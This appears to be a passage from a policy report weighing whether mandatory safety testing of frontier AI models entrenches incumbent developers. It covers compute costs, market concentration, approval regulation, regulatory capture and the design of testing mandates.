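Distillation is not illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. AEI's *DeepSeek's Direct Challenge to Antitrust Orthodoxy* criticizes it for letting competitors "piggyback" on others' innovations. For entrenchment, its legality matters less than the dependence it creates. A company that learns from the leader's outputs can follow cheaply, but it needs the leader to keep publishing strong models, and it can't overtake the leader by copying. If Washington's account is right, DeepSeek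 did this, and its success doesn't show whether a newcomer could also lead cheaply.

### Can they keep up?

Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has computing power equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The figure is based on satellite images of cooling equipment and estimates of chip sales. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much computing power.

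A developer that used chips as efficiently as DeepSeek did with V3 would need about 85 million chip-hours for a training run of 10^26 operations. That would take about six weeks on the whole Huawei site and about three days on Colossus 2. Real runs would be slower, since efficiency falls as more chips work together. Six weeks is manageable for one run, but a developer also needs computing power for experiments and for serving customers.

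The shortage extends beyond a single site. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. Chinese developers had relied on smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in nearby countries, and the outputs of American models, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. In November 2026, the US government and American developers moved against all three. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could grow to as much as nine months.

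These limits come from export controls and incumbents' countermeasures, so they don't support the claim that testing protects incumbents. But they weaken the reply, because it relies on Chinese challengers to keep the market open, and the US government is trying to hold those companies back. The amounts are also far larger than any testing bill. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the capital cost of the Huawei site at $6.4 billion, about 500 times the cost of a year of thorough testing.

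### Cheap entry or cheap testing

A defender of testing mandates who says that a newcomer can reach the frontier for $5.6 million can't also say that the cost of testing is negligible. Wilson's $235,000 set of tests is a tiny fraction of Gemini's training cost, but it equals 4.2% of the $5.6 million for V3 and 80% of the additional $294,000 that DeepSeek spent to make R1.

The next table extends the comparison to the two yearly testing budgets calculated earlier. The last two rows assume a company pays as much per operation as DeepSeek paid for V3.

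| Training run | Cost of run | Wilson's tests, $235,000 | Lean year, $2.3 million | Thorough year, $12.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | $191 million | 0.12% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | $5.6 million | 4.2% | 41% | 219% |
| 10^25 operations at V3's price | $17 million | 1.4% | 14% | 72% |
| 10^26 operations at V3's price | $170 million | 0.14% | 1.4% | 7.2% |

One reply open to defenders is that the $5.6 million leaves out much of what DeepSeek spent. If it spent, say, $200 million on research, staff and failed runs before V3, the lean year of testing falls to about 1% of that spending. But then entry was never cheap, and DeepSeek is much weaker evidence that newcomers can still reach the frontier.

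The coverage threshold offers a better way to reconcile the claims that entry is cheap and that testing is cheap. A $5.6 million run is far too small to trigger the American duties. Even at DeepSeek's low prices, the smallest run that crosses 10^26 operations costs about $170 million, and the lean programme is a minor expense for a company that spends that much on a single run. Both claims can hold if the first is about followers below the threshold and the second is about would-be leaders above it.

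How long this lasts depends on where lawmakers set the threshold and on the price of computing. A run at the European threshold of 10^25 operations would cost $17 million, and the thorough programme would cost nearly three-quarters as much. If the price of an operation fell by a factor of ten, a run at the American threshold would also cost $17 million, and the same problem would arise there.

### Foreign models that stay available

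Provos instead argues that a testing mandate would bind law-abiding American companies, while the Chinese models GLM and Kimi would remain available abroad and to anyone in the United States willing to ignore the law. To prevent that domestic use, the government would have to restrict who may distribute, host or sell foreign models in the country. He also fears that countries looking for cheap models they can run themselves would turn to China.

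This objection is hard to combine with the claim that mandates entrench incumbents. If customers can switch to Kimi at a lower price, a mandate that raises American costs gives American incumbents less protection and may leave them worse off. The two objections are compatible only where customers won't use Chinese models, which may be true of some banks and government agencies. Amazon pitched Ergo as an American alternative to Chinese models, which suggests that it sees a market among such customers. An American challenger could then have to pay for testing, as the incumbents do, and also lose price-conscious customers to foreign rivals that don't.

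For now, the unequal treatment is smaller than Provos implies. An American company that trained a model with as little computation as V4 Pro would also be exempt from the state laws. Treatment would become unequal for larger models, or if officials enforced a capability threshold only against domestic developers.

Governments can still test foreign open-weight models. CAISI evaluated V4 Pro by running the published weights on rented chips, so taxpayers covered the cost and DeepSeek had no paperwork to do. But when British and American testers examined Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop software exploits, and the two governments could only publish a warning for anyone running the model privately.

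## What else keeps the frontier concentrated, and could testing help challengers?

DeepSeek and its peers are months behind the frontier, but very few companies lead it. Defenders of testing reply that this concentration has other causes. Wilson blames the cost of training and points to deals that three start-ups made with larger companies in 2024. In the first, Microsoft hired Inflection AI's co-founders and most of its staff and paid the company $650 million for a licence, according to *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024). Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, as did Google DeepMind with Character.AI. No testing mandate caused these deals. Wilson's remedy is competition policy and antitrust enforcement, and she sees no reason to let companies release untested models in the meantime.

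The timing supports her, because spending was already concentrated before the law existed. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's own products accounted for 39% of spending on generative AI, and Microsoft's, which ran on OpenAI's models, accounted for another 30%.

### How concentrated is the market?

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal firms score 2,000. US competition agencies call a market highly concentrated when its HHI is above 1,800. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated or collected the index for each layer of the industry.

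| Layer | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (largest firm) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three) | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (largest firm) | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |

On these figures, the models are the least concentrated layer. This seems to conflict with the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which describes a consensus that concentration in general-purpose AI is high.

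Much of the difference probably comes from what Akimitsu measured. The model figure covers usage on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models, and its customers are probably more willing than most to switch. Chinese developers had about 66% of the activity there in July 2026, although their revenue is tiny compared with Anthropic's. An index based on spending would almost certainly be higher. If OpenAI and Microsoft count as one supplier, their 69% share of 2023 spending gives an HHI of about 4,800 by itself.

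A market with few leaders can still be fiercely competitive. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had models better than the original GPT-4, by Korinek and Vipra's count, and OpenAI had cut the price of its output by 92% in under 20 months.

### What keeps newcomers out

Korinek and Vipra divide the cost of a model into a very large fixed cost for initial training, a smaller fixed cost for adapting it to each use, and a low cost for each answer. A company with many customers can spread the training cost across all of them, and the same model can write code, edit text and plan holidays. Spending on computing for frontier models grew about threefold a year over 15 years. At that rate, a $100 million training run becomes a $3 billion one in three years. The thorough testing programme priced earlier at $12.2 million a year would have to grow to about $360 million a year to rise in proportion.

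**Computing power** is scarce as well as expensive. One company supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, the chips that train and run models. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out that scarcity favours firms that can reserve capacity years in advance. Firms with better access to chips build better models, attract customers and use the revenue to buy the next generation of chips.

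Computing power also attracts **talent**, because researchers generally prefer employers who can give them enough of it to work on leading models.

**Data** favours companies that already run search engines, email services or social networks. Newcomers can replace some of it with synthetic data generated by AI models, but that takes more computing power. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes a theoretical model in which users' data improve a product and so attract more users. If this effect is strong enough relative to how quickly data go stale, the industry tends towards a natural monopoly. Events up to 2024 fit the theory badly, since OpenAI had by far the most users but rivals still caught up with its models. The effect may matter more now that developers rely more on training after the initial run.

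A good model also needs **distribution**. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025) argues that specialised models struggle to gain ground, even when they are better at their speciality, because users habitually use one general-purpose interface.

**Partnerships** combine several of these advantages. Microsoft had put close to $14 billion into OpenAI by late 2024, and Alphabet and Amazon had invested in Anthropic. In October 2024, OpenAI insisted that investors in its latest funding round, including the chipmaker Nvidia, not invest in its rivals. A challenger's potential backer could therefore have already promised not to fund it.

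Some barriers are falling. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists lower running costs, smaller models, open weights and rented cloud capacity. These help a company that wants to build a useful product more than one that wants to lead the frontier.

### What competition law can reach

Wilson's diagnosis holds up better than her remedy. Competition authorities can challenge exclusive investment terms or a hiring deal that amounts to a takeover. In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into partnerships between cloud companies and AI laboratories. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, a summary of an earlier draft of Korinek and Vipra's study, warns that AI firms will have growing incentives to merge with chip and data suppliers and with makers of consumer products.

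But antitrust can't make training cheap. If a court split an AI company in two, each half would have to pay as much to train its next frontier model as the whole company would have. Akimitsu adds that the most concentrated layers, such as chip packaging and the refining of some minerals, are under foreign or state control, where American antitrust law can't reach them. Governments contest those layers with export controls and industrial policy.

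### When a small cost decides the matter

None of this proves that testing is harmless. Even if training costs explain nearly all of the concentration, the cost of testing may still stop one more company from entering.

Suppose two challengers each need $2 billion to enter the market. Success would be worth $5.05 billion to either, and failure would be worth nothing. Investors give the first a 40% chance of success and the second 60%. The table subtracts three years of the two testing budgets worked out earlier and ignores interest.

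| $ million | First challenger | Second challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of entering | 2,020 | 3,030 |
| Expected profit without testing | 20 | 1,030 |
| After three lean years (6.9) | 13 | 1,023 |
| After three thorough years (36.6) | −17 | 993 |

The thorough programme stops the first challenger and barely affects the second. It raises the chance of success a challenger needs to break even from 39.6% to 40.3%, so it deters only companies whose chances fall between those figures. If challengers' chances were spread evenly between 20% and 60%, testing would deter about one in 28 of those that would otherwise enter. Adding one four-week wait, costing the $77 million estimated earlier, raises that to about one in nine.

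Other costs have the same effect. If computing made up half of the $2 billion, a 10% rise in its price would add $100 million, nearly three times the cost of the thorough programme. Critics are right that a small cost can be decisive, but it will be for few firms, and it can't explain why there were so few firms to begin with.

Those few may still matter a good deal. Losing one of 20 equal competitors raises the HHI from 500 to 526, while losing one of five raises it from 2,000 to 2,500. The more concentrated a market is, the more each deterred challenger would have added to competition, and defenders who stress how concentrated the frontier is should accept that.

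### How a certificate could help an unknown firm

The same example shows how testing could encourage entry. Raising a challenger's chance of success by one percentage point is worth $50.5 million, more than three years of thorough testing would cost. If passing the tests won the challenger enough customers to raise its chance from 40% to 41%, the mandate would leave it better off.

Passing a safety test might win challengers customers because buyers can't easily judge a model's safety and so rely on the seller's name. For example, a bank that fears a failure costing $10 million might put the risk at 5% with a well-known supplier and 20% with an unknown one. The unknown supplier would then have to charge $1.5 million less to compensate. If both models passed a test that every safe model passes and that catches three-quarters of unsafe ones, the bank's estimates would fall to about 1.3% and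 5.9%. The necessary discount would shrink to about $460,000, so the certificate would help both suppliers, but the unknown one more.

Government purchases show how much an established name can help. Wilson notes that US Africa Command bought OpenAI's technology from Microsoft, and that Anthropic offered Claude to intelligence and defence agencies through a partnership with Palantir and Amazon's cloud business. She uses these examples to argue that testing would not cut the military off from new models, but they also suggest that young AI companies can rely on a larger partner's reputation to reassure cautious buyers. A trusted certificate might make them less dependent on such partners.

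Whether buyers would value a frontier safety certificate depends on what it covers. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating frontier AI, mentions that OpenAI has outsiders try to break into its systems. A bank would care about the result because its own data may be at stake. The bank has less reason to care whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. That harm would fall mostly on the public, which is one reason to require a test for it by law, but also why passing may win the developer few customers.

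### A model of approval and confidence

Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009), in *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*, analyzed the economics of this effect for products such as drugs and loans. In their model, nobody knows a product's true quality. The firm can run up to two public pass-or-fail tests, then submits the product for approval or withdraws it. The regulator can veto the product and sets a higher standard than the firm would.

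Suppose the evidence so far is equivalent to four successes in ten trials, which puts expected quality at 0.40, and the regulator requires 0.41. Without a regulator, the firm would start selling immediately, since another test costs money and doesn't improve the product. With one, it has to test. A pass raises expected quality to 5/11, or 0.45, which is good enough; a failure lowers it to 4/11, or 0.36. Either result reduces the uncertainty. (In the full model, only the firm knows how strong its starting evidence is, so the regulator sometimes approves weak products and rejects good ones.)

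In the second half of the model, customers use one product at a time and learn its quality from experience. They lose something by giving up a product, so when they know little about the alternatives, they stay too long with one that is worse or more expensive. Approval reduces that uncertainty, so customers switch sooner to better or cheaper products, even if they have no particular dislike of risk. That would help a challenger trying to win an incumbent's customers with a lower price.

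Carpenter and colleagues cite some evidence consistent with this. One study found that Americans ate more of the foods that states regulated. Another found that occupational licensing can help minority workers where employers find it expensive to judge quality, because a licence gives employers a better basis for judgment than prejudice. An unknown AI company is in a somewhat similar position to these workers.

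The model doesn't establish that approval would help challengers on balance. It has only one firm at the regulatory stage, so it can't show how many others the cost of approval would keep out. It also leaves out sudden disasters, which are the main concern of frontier testing. And the benefit disappears if customers distrust the regulator or never learn the results.

A critic could also ask why this requires a law, since a challenger can already hire an outside evaluator to build its reputation. In the model, the law adds a veto, which makes the firm test more than it would choose to and makes the results public, whereas a firm that tested voluntarily could choose to publish only the favorable ones.

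That answer is a problem for defenders who prefer scheduled audits to approvals, because a buyer learns little about a particular model from a compliance audit. Approval of each model would be a much clearer signal, but the challenger would have to wait for it.

### Approval regulation for AI

*Certified Safe* adapts the US Federal Aviation Administration's process for new aircraft. A developer would need permission before training a model with more than 10^26 operations. During training, the developer and a new federal agency would agree on a list of safety requirements and an experiment to check each one. The developer would run the experiments after training, and the agency would verify the results before allowing release. The proposal cites Carpenter and colleagues for the claim that approval also gives consumers useful knowledge.

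It sorts the obstacles to this scheme by difficulty and calls the burden on small firms and new entrants a "shallow challenge". Few small firms would reach the threshold, and the agency could give newcomers subsidies and extra help, funded partly by fees on the companies it regulates. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long charged such fees, which supplied $2.4 billion of its $4.6 billion budget for the safety of medical products in 2024. On this report's figures, five incumbents could pay for one challenger's thorough testing at about $2.4 million each a year.

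Subsidies answer the objection about money fairly well. But *Certified Safe* acknowledges that firms with many past applications also tend to get faster approvals and need to supply less evidence, and subsidies don't remove that advantage. Extra help from the agency might narrow the gap for a first-time applicant.

The proposal also treats regulatory delay as a separate and much harder problem, but the two are largely the same for a challenger because of what it loses by waiting. The FDA's median review time for a new drug fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. AI experiments should be far quicker than clinical trials.

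### When the certificate becomes the barrier

Certification helps a newcomer only if the newcomer can get certified. Akimitsu's analysis of minerals is a useful comparison. A rise in an input's price raises the cost of the finished product in proportion to the input's share of that cost. Gallium's share of a chip's cost is so small that even a large price increase barely matters, but a manufacturer can't make the chip without gallium.

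A shortage of qualified evaluators could hold back challengers under a testing mandate, even if testing is cheap. If a year of testing costs 1.2% of a $1 billion training run, doubling its price adds only another 1.2%. But if every qualified evaluator is busy, a challenger may be unable to sell its model at all.

Competition among evaluators wouldn't necessarily solve this either. *Certified Safe* expresses doubt that a few frontier projects a year could support a competitive market of private regulators. The evaluators that survived would probably be those with regular work from incumbents, and a first-time client might have to wait behind those incumbents.

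Buyers' preferences could further narrow the choice of evaluators. Suppose the law accepts reports from ten evaluators, but banks trust only the two best known, and incumbents have booked both. The first challenger in the earlier example could still satisfy the law by hiring one of the other eight, but it would pay the $36.6 million without gaining the extra customers that were supposed to justify the expense.

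## Does the risk of capture count against any mandate?

Incumbents that book the best-known evaluators may just be preparing for their own tests, so a rule can help them even if no one planned it. Regulatory capture is a separate objection, because an incumbent can capture even a rule that costs little to obey. It might persuade legislators to accept a $50,000 benchmark as proof of safety when it wrote that benchmark to suit its own models.

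A costly rule can also entrench incumbents while doing good, even if no one has captured the regulator. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a new drug safe and effective far more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their cost led many smaller banks to leave the market.

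### Why an industry might want regulation

The economist George Stigler set out the best-known theory of capture in his 1971 paper *The theory of economic regulation*. He argued that an industry usually acquires regulation for itself, and that the regulation "is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An industry has reason to prefer limits on entry to cash from the state, because a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it, while limits on entry keep the gains with existing firms.

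His examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had not allowed a new major carrier since its creation in 1938. In trucking, the number of federally licensed carriers fell for decades, even though the freight they hauled grew immensely and more than 5,000 applications for new certificates came in each year. Voters can't easily stop this, because they elect representatives with wide discretion instead of voting on each rule. A small industry with a lot at stake can press those representatives harder than millions of customers who each lose a little.

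Some of Stigler's evidence fits the charge against AI mandates less well. Texas and Louisiana set a 7,000-pound load limit for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railways, but a 14,000-pound limit for trucks that served only one. In this case an older industry, the railways, was holding back a new one. Stigler also found that small firms often get more from regulation than their size would suggest. Under the original oil import quotas, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest received 3.8%. Exemptions for small AI developers follow the same pattern.

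Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006) reviews later work on how firms gain influence, including through job offers to officials, selective information and threats. Its broad definition of capture, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), covers any process by which special interests affect state intervention. By that definition, a company that successfully lobbies against a testing mandate has captured policy just as much as one that obtains a mandate it likes.

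In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked in government, explained how self-interested firms win public support. He observed that people often want the protection that regulation provides. Lee explains the metaphor in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters*. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained when the law banned legal sales on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds, which made it politically possible.

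The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists who supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, and incumbent developers to the bootleggers who profited from them. It accepts that many advocates are sincere but says the alliance can still produce rules that favour incumbents. That is a fair warning, but the same alliance could form behind a good rule, so the fact that incumbents profit from a rule doesn't settle whether the harm it targets is real.

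### What would prove capture?

Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that anyone alleging capture should say what the public interest required, in terms that others can dispute, and show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest. The accuser should also show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. This is a higher standard than the common practice of inferring capture from the fact that a rule helps an industry.

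In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that had created a federal railway commission, because the railways could make use of the commission. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what Olney predicted, not what the commission did. David Sacks's accusation that Anthropic was running a "regulatory capture strategy" is similarly incomplete. Anthropic has publicly supported state laws, but Sacks would also have to show that those laws served the company at the public's expense and that the company intended this.

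Carpenter and Moss also distinguish two degrees of capture. Under weak capture, special interests make a rule worse than it could have been, but the public is still better off than with no rule. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government repealed the rule or replaced it entirely. In the book's conclusion, *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, they suspect that strong capture is quite rare. They add that some agencies resist capture better than others, which suggests that good institutions can prevent much of it, for instance by developing their own expertise.

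They admit that their demanding standard will miss some real cases of capture. They think the airline board comes closest to meeting it, but they have doubts about even that case. Their optimism is also based mostly on established American agencies, some of which have had decades to build the expertise and reputation that a new AI regulator would start without.

### What AI companies ask for

The most direct evidence about AI comes from 17 interviews that Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) conducted in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* They spoke to policy experts from government, research and civil society, most of them American, and did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. They showed each expert a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

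| Channel of influence | Interviews | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Frame policy as a race with China, or promote their own safety policies as the standard |
| Advocacy | 13 | Meet officials, hold dinners and briefings |
| Academia | 10 | Fund laboratories and provide computing power |
| Managing information | 9 | Withhold details of models, publicise favourable examples |
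| Status | 7 | Use the prestige and technical reputation of executives |
| Media | 7 | Influence news coverage |

Most of the experts feared this influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two doubted it was happening. One said barriers to entry were not yet a goal because developers had not successfully commercialised their products. The other said the idea "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs".

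A former congressional staffer's account was closer to the critics' view. The staffer suggested that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new spending while competitors have to match them. Niels Provos makes the same argument about Anthropic's framework.

Most interviewees did not think that companies had captured American AI policy. The interviews are useful evidence about what companies wanted in early 2024, but the sample is small, and the table shows how many experts thought a channel of influence was important, not how often it worked. One reason for doubting capture no longer holds, because the leading developers now have large sales to protect.

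Challengers lobby too. Two experts mentioned Mistral, a French start-up. Its co-founder Cédric O, a former senior official, pressed for a provision that would have exempted the company from requirements in the EU's AI Act. A larger study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), used news articles about major AI events to map companies' methods. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* reports that the researchers identified 27 patterns of corporate capture and likened the methods to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News reports can document attempts at influence, but they seldom establish what the law would have been without those attempts.

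### The case for having no mandate

Opponents of a mandate can argue that testing rules are unusually easy to capture without proving that companies have already captured AI policy. Regulators need technical help, and much of the expertise is at the companies they would regulate. *Law Proofing the Future* names rapid innovation, this gap in knowledge and the concentration of resources as conditions that favour capture, and warns that lawmakers who rush may invite it.

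Capture can happen without corruption. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that it often results from ordinary contact, because officials find it hard not to defer to a company that understands the risks better than they do. An incumbent's engineers might sincerely recommend the tests they know best. A challenger that built its model differently would then have to pass tests designed around the incumbent's product.

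Ball's more original objection is that groups outside the AI industry could capture the regulator. Advanced AI threatens the income of teachers, doctors, lawyers, financial firms and media companies, which include some of the most powerful interest groups in American politics. A central regulator with general powers over frontier AI would give all of them a single place to apply pressure. Lawyers, for example, could ask it to require that a licensed lawyer review any legal work an AI does. Ball thinks legislatures should settle such conflicts openly, and he proposes an opt-in system of private oversight instead of a central regulator.

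The railways' campaign against trucks shows that Ball's worry is realistic. But rules of this kind would hurt incumbent developers as well as challengers, so AI companies could not use them to entrench themselves. Ball also writes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. His objection is strongest against a regulator with broad powers. A regulator that could only check whether AI systems help with biological or cyber attacks would be of little use to the lawyers.

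A captured rule may also long outlast the reasons for it. Erick Erickson's column *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026) notes that the airline board never approved a new major carrier in 40 years. Firms that have paid to comply with a rule may come to like it. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to cotton dust limits once they had met them, and inferred that the cost of complying was keeping newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss answer that inertia or public support could equally explain why the firms stopped asking. The danger is greater for AI in one respect, because a test can become obsolete within a year or two while the law still requires it.

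The case against any mandate is strongest if other measures can provide the same protection. Courts can make developers pay for the harm their models cause, which gives insurers a reason to inspect a model before covering it. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and software firms can fix security flaws faster. Screening and faster fixes protect against the misuse of any model, including foreign ones that no American mandate covers. The R Street Institute would let private evaluators and insurers compete to set standards, and it expects those that vouch for unsafe models to lose credibility and customers. None of these measures requires an official to approve a model, so incumbents have less to capture.

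But each alternative leaves gaps. Liability deters a company only up to what the company can pay. A challenger with $200 million can't compensate the victims of a $10 billion disaster, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the disaster. Downstream enforcement can fail when there are too many crimes to pursue. Ball imagines AI agents committing 10,000 frauds in a day. The police pursue each case, but the developer has little duty to prevent the next.

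Private evaluators can also fail. The R Street Institute cites credit-rating agencies as a model of private assurance. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) uses the same agencies as a warning, because the banks that issued bonds paid for the ratings, which gave the agencies a strong incentive to please them. AI developers that choose and pay their own evaluators would create the same incentive.

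### Capture without a mandate

The main reply is that companies also use their influence to keep rules weak or prevent them. Moss and Carpenter call this corrosive capture, and think it is now probably much more common than efforts to expand regulation. If they are right, abandoning a mandate may give the industry what it wanted.

Yew and Judge describe how testing itself can serve this purpose. Developers present their evaluations as rigorous enough to support voluntary safety commitments. But they call the science of evaluation "nascent" when legislators propose to make it compulsory. In a 2024 letter about California's SB 1047, Dario Amodei called this "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

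He may have been right, since a law can lock in a bad test. Yew and Judge don't claim that evaluations are useless either. But a company can benefit from delay whether or not its argument is sound. Critics who distrust an incumbent that asks for regulation should be equally suspicious of one that asks legislators to wait.

Corrosive capture is hard to prove. For example, the removal of yearly audits from California's SB 53 isn't enough to establish it. A critic would also have to show that the audits would have served the public and that companies caused their removal.

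Companies may also support a mandate as part of a bargain that weakens other laws. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), Zephyr Teachout writes that AI companies have asked for their own regulator, an end to state rules and immunity from laws against collusion. A federal mandate obtained on those terms could leave incumbents less constrained overall. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) nevertheless want Congress to create a new expert agency. They argue that relying on laws written for other industries and purposes causes problems that accumulate, as hasty patches do in software.

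Incumbents would also gain little from some mandates, such as one that costs too little to drive out any rival or one that delays only the leader's models. Stigler accepted that some regulations plainly burden the industry they cover, though he considered them exceptions.

Evidence against one design may have little bearing on another. The airline board could refuse a competent applicant because it thought the market had enough airlines. A yearly safety audit gives officials no such power, so the board's record is a better argument against licences that ration entry than against audits. According to an essay on regulatory capture in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago centre named after Stigler, capture alone rarely justifies dismantling a whole system of regulation.

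### Comparing a mandate with the alternatives

Moss and Carpenter offer a simple way to weigh these arguments. They start with a rule's benefits, subtract its costs and the loss from capture, and ask whether the result clears a minimum. Before a law exists, nobody knows whether an industry will capture it, so the loss has to be multiplied by its probability:

Value of a mandate = harm prevented − compliance cost − (probability of capture × loss if captured)

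A mandate is worth having if this value is positive and higher than that of the best alternative, calculated in the same way.

Suppose, for illustration, that a mandate would prevent $1 billion of harm in an average year and cost $200 million, including delays. If the industry captured it, the public would lose $700 million because the tests became too weak and $500 million because fewer challengers competed, or $1.2 billion in all. The best alternative, liability combined with better security, would prevent $600 million of harm and cost $150 million. Capture would reduce its value by $500 million, for example because companies persuaded legislators to cap damages.

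| Probability of capturing the mandate | Value of mandate, $ million a year | Alternative, if its own risk of capture is 10% | Alternative, if its risk equals the mandate's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 680 | 400 | 400 |
| 20% | 560 | 400 | 350 |
| 40% | 320 | 400 | 250 |
| 60% | 80 | 400 | 150 |
| 80% | −160 | 400 | 50 |

The mandate is better than doing nothing until its probability of capture reaches 67%. If the alternative, liability and security rules, has only a 10% risk of capture, it becomes the better choice once the mandate's risk reaches 33%. If companies can capture both equally easily, the mandate is better until the risk reaches 50%. At a 40% risk for the mandate, the right choice therefore depends on whether liability and security rules are harder to capture than tests.

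The kind of capture also matters. Under weak capture, in which companies only weaken the tests, the mandate would still be worth $100 million a year. Under strong capture, in which they also use the mandate to keep out challengers, it would leave the public $400 million worse off than no rule.

Lawmakers can also adopt a mandate alongside liability and better security. They should then judge the mandate only by the harm it prevents that the other measures would not, and by the costs it adds.

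Nobody has good estimates of these quantities, and the harm prevented may be the hardest to judge. The $1 billion could come from cutting the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 3% to 2%. If the chance fell by only half a percentage point, the mandate would prevent $500 million of harm, and the alternative with a 10% risk would be better even if capture were impossible. If the chance fell by two points, and capture still destroyed 70% of the protection, the mandate would be better than that alternative as long as the probability of capture was below 74%.

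## Which design choices would limit burden and capture?

Lawmakers can write a mandate in ways that reduce both the burden of complying and the risk of capture. The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed attempt before Congress, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for it. Other proposals rely more on private regulators, protection from lawsuits, or AI that does the compliance work.

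### Sparing smaller firms

The usual way to protect small firms from fixed costs is to give larger ones heavier duties, as the FRONTIER Act's tiers do. This gives companies just above a threshold a reason to lobby, since they would save money if officials raised it. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives lets officials raise the thresholds but never lower them. A company with influence over the regulator could therefore get itself exempted from the heavier duties, but it couldn't have them extended to a smaller rival. This rule, which King criticises on safety grounds, gives challengers some protection.

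However, an exempt firm's models go unchecked. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a working paper from the Institute for Law and AI, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) propose covering firms later instead of exempting them. A legislature would pass a rule now, but an "automatability trigger" would delay its effect until AI has cut the cost of compliance below a set level. O'Keefe and Frazier, who place themselves on opposite sides of the argument over how much to regulate, argue that by then the rule should favour large firms less.

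They expect AI agents to take over much of the work, including attacking a model to find its weaknesses, running standard evaluations, writing transparency reports and corresponding with regulators. Agents can't do physical tasks, such as guarding a data centre.

If AI did 80% of the staff and legal work in the testing budgets worked out earlier, the lean programme would fall from $2.3 million a year to about $0.8 million, and the thorough one from $12.2 million to $5.7 million, before paying for the AI. Spending on computing, human trials, software flaws and outside auditors would not change. A trigger set at $1 million would therefore bring the lean programme into force and might postpone the thorough one indefinitely.

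The danger may also arise before compliance becomes cheap. Someone has to decide when the condition is met, and companies that want a delay will say compliance is still expensive. A challenger might have to buy the best compliance tools from the incumbents it competes with. O'Keefe and Frazier also recommend that regulators automate their own work. Otherwise a small agency could receive far more machine-written paperwork than its staff can read.

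### Who chooses and pays the evaluator?

An evaluator that depends on a developer for its income has a reason to judge that developer leniently. The FRONTIER Act bans tying payment for the yearly compliance audit to its result, but the developer still chooses the auditor and can hire a different one the next year.

Suppose an evaluator makes a profit of $300,000 a year from each of four developers and expects to keep each for five years, so each client is worth $1.5 million. A harsh report has a 40% chance of losing the client, an expected loss of $600,000. An unduly soft report has a 5% chance of leading officials to revoke the evaluator's licence, which would lose it all four clients, an expected loss of $300,000. An evaluator that cared only about money would therefore write the soft report, unless the chance of losing its licence rose to at least 10%. The ban on payment by result would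 not help, because the developer pays the full fee and then leaves.

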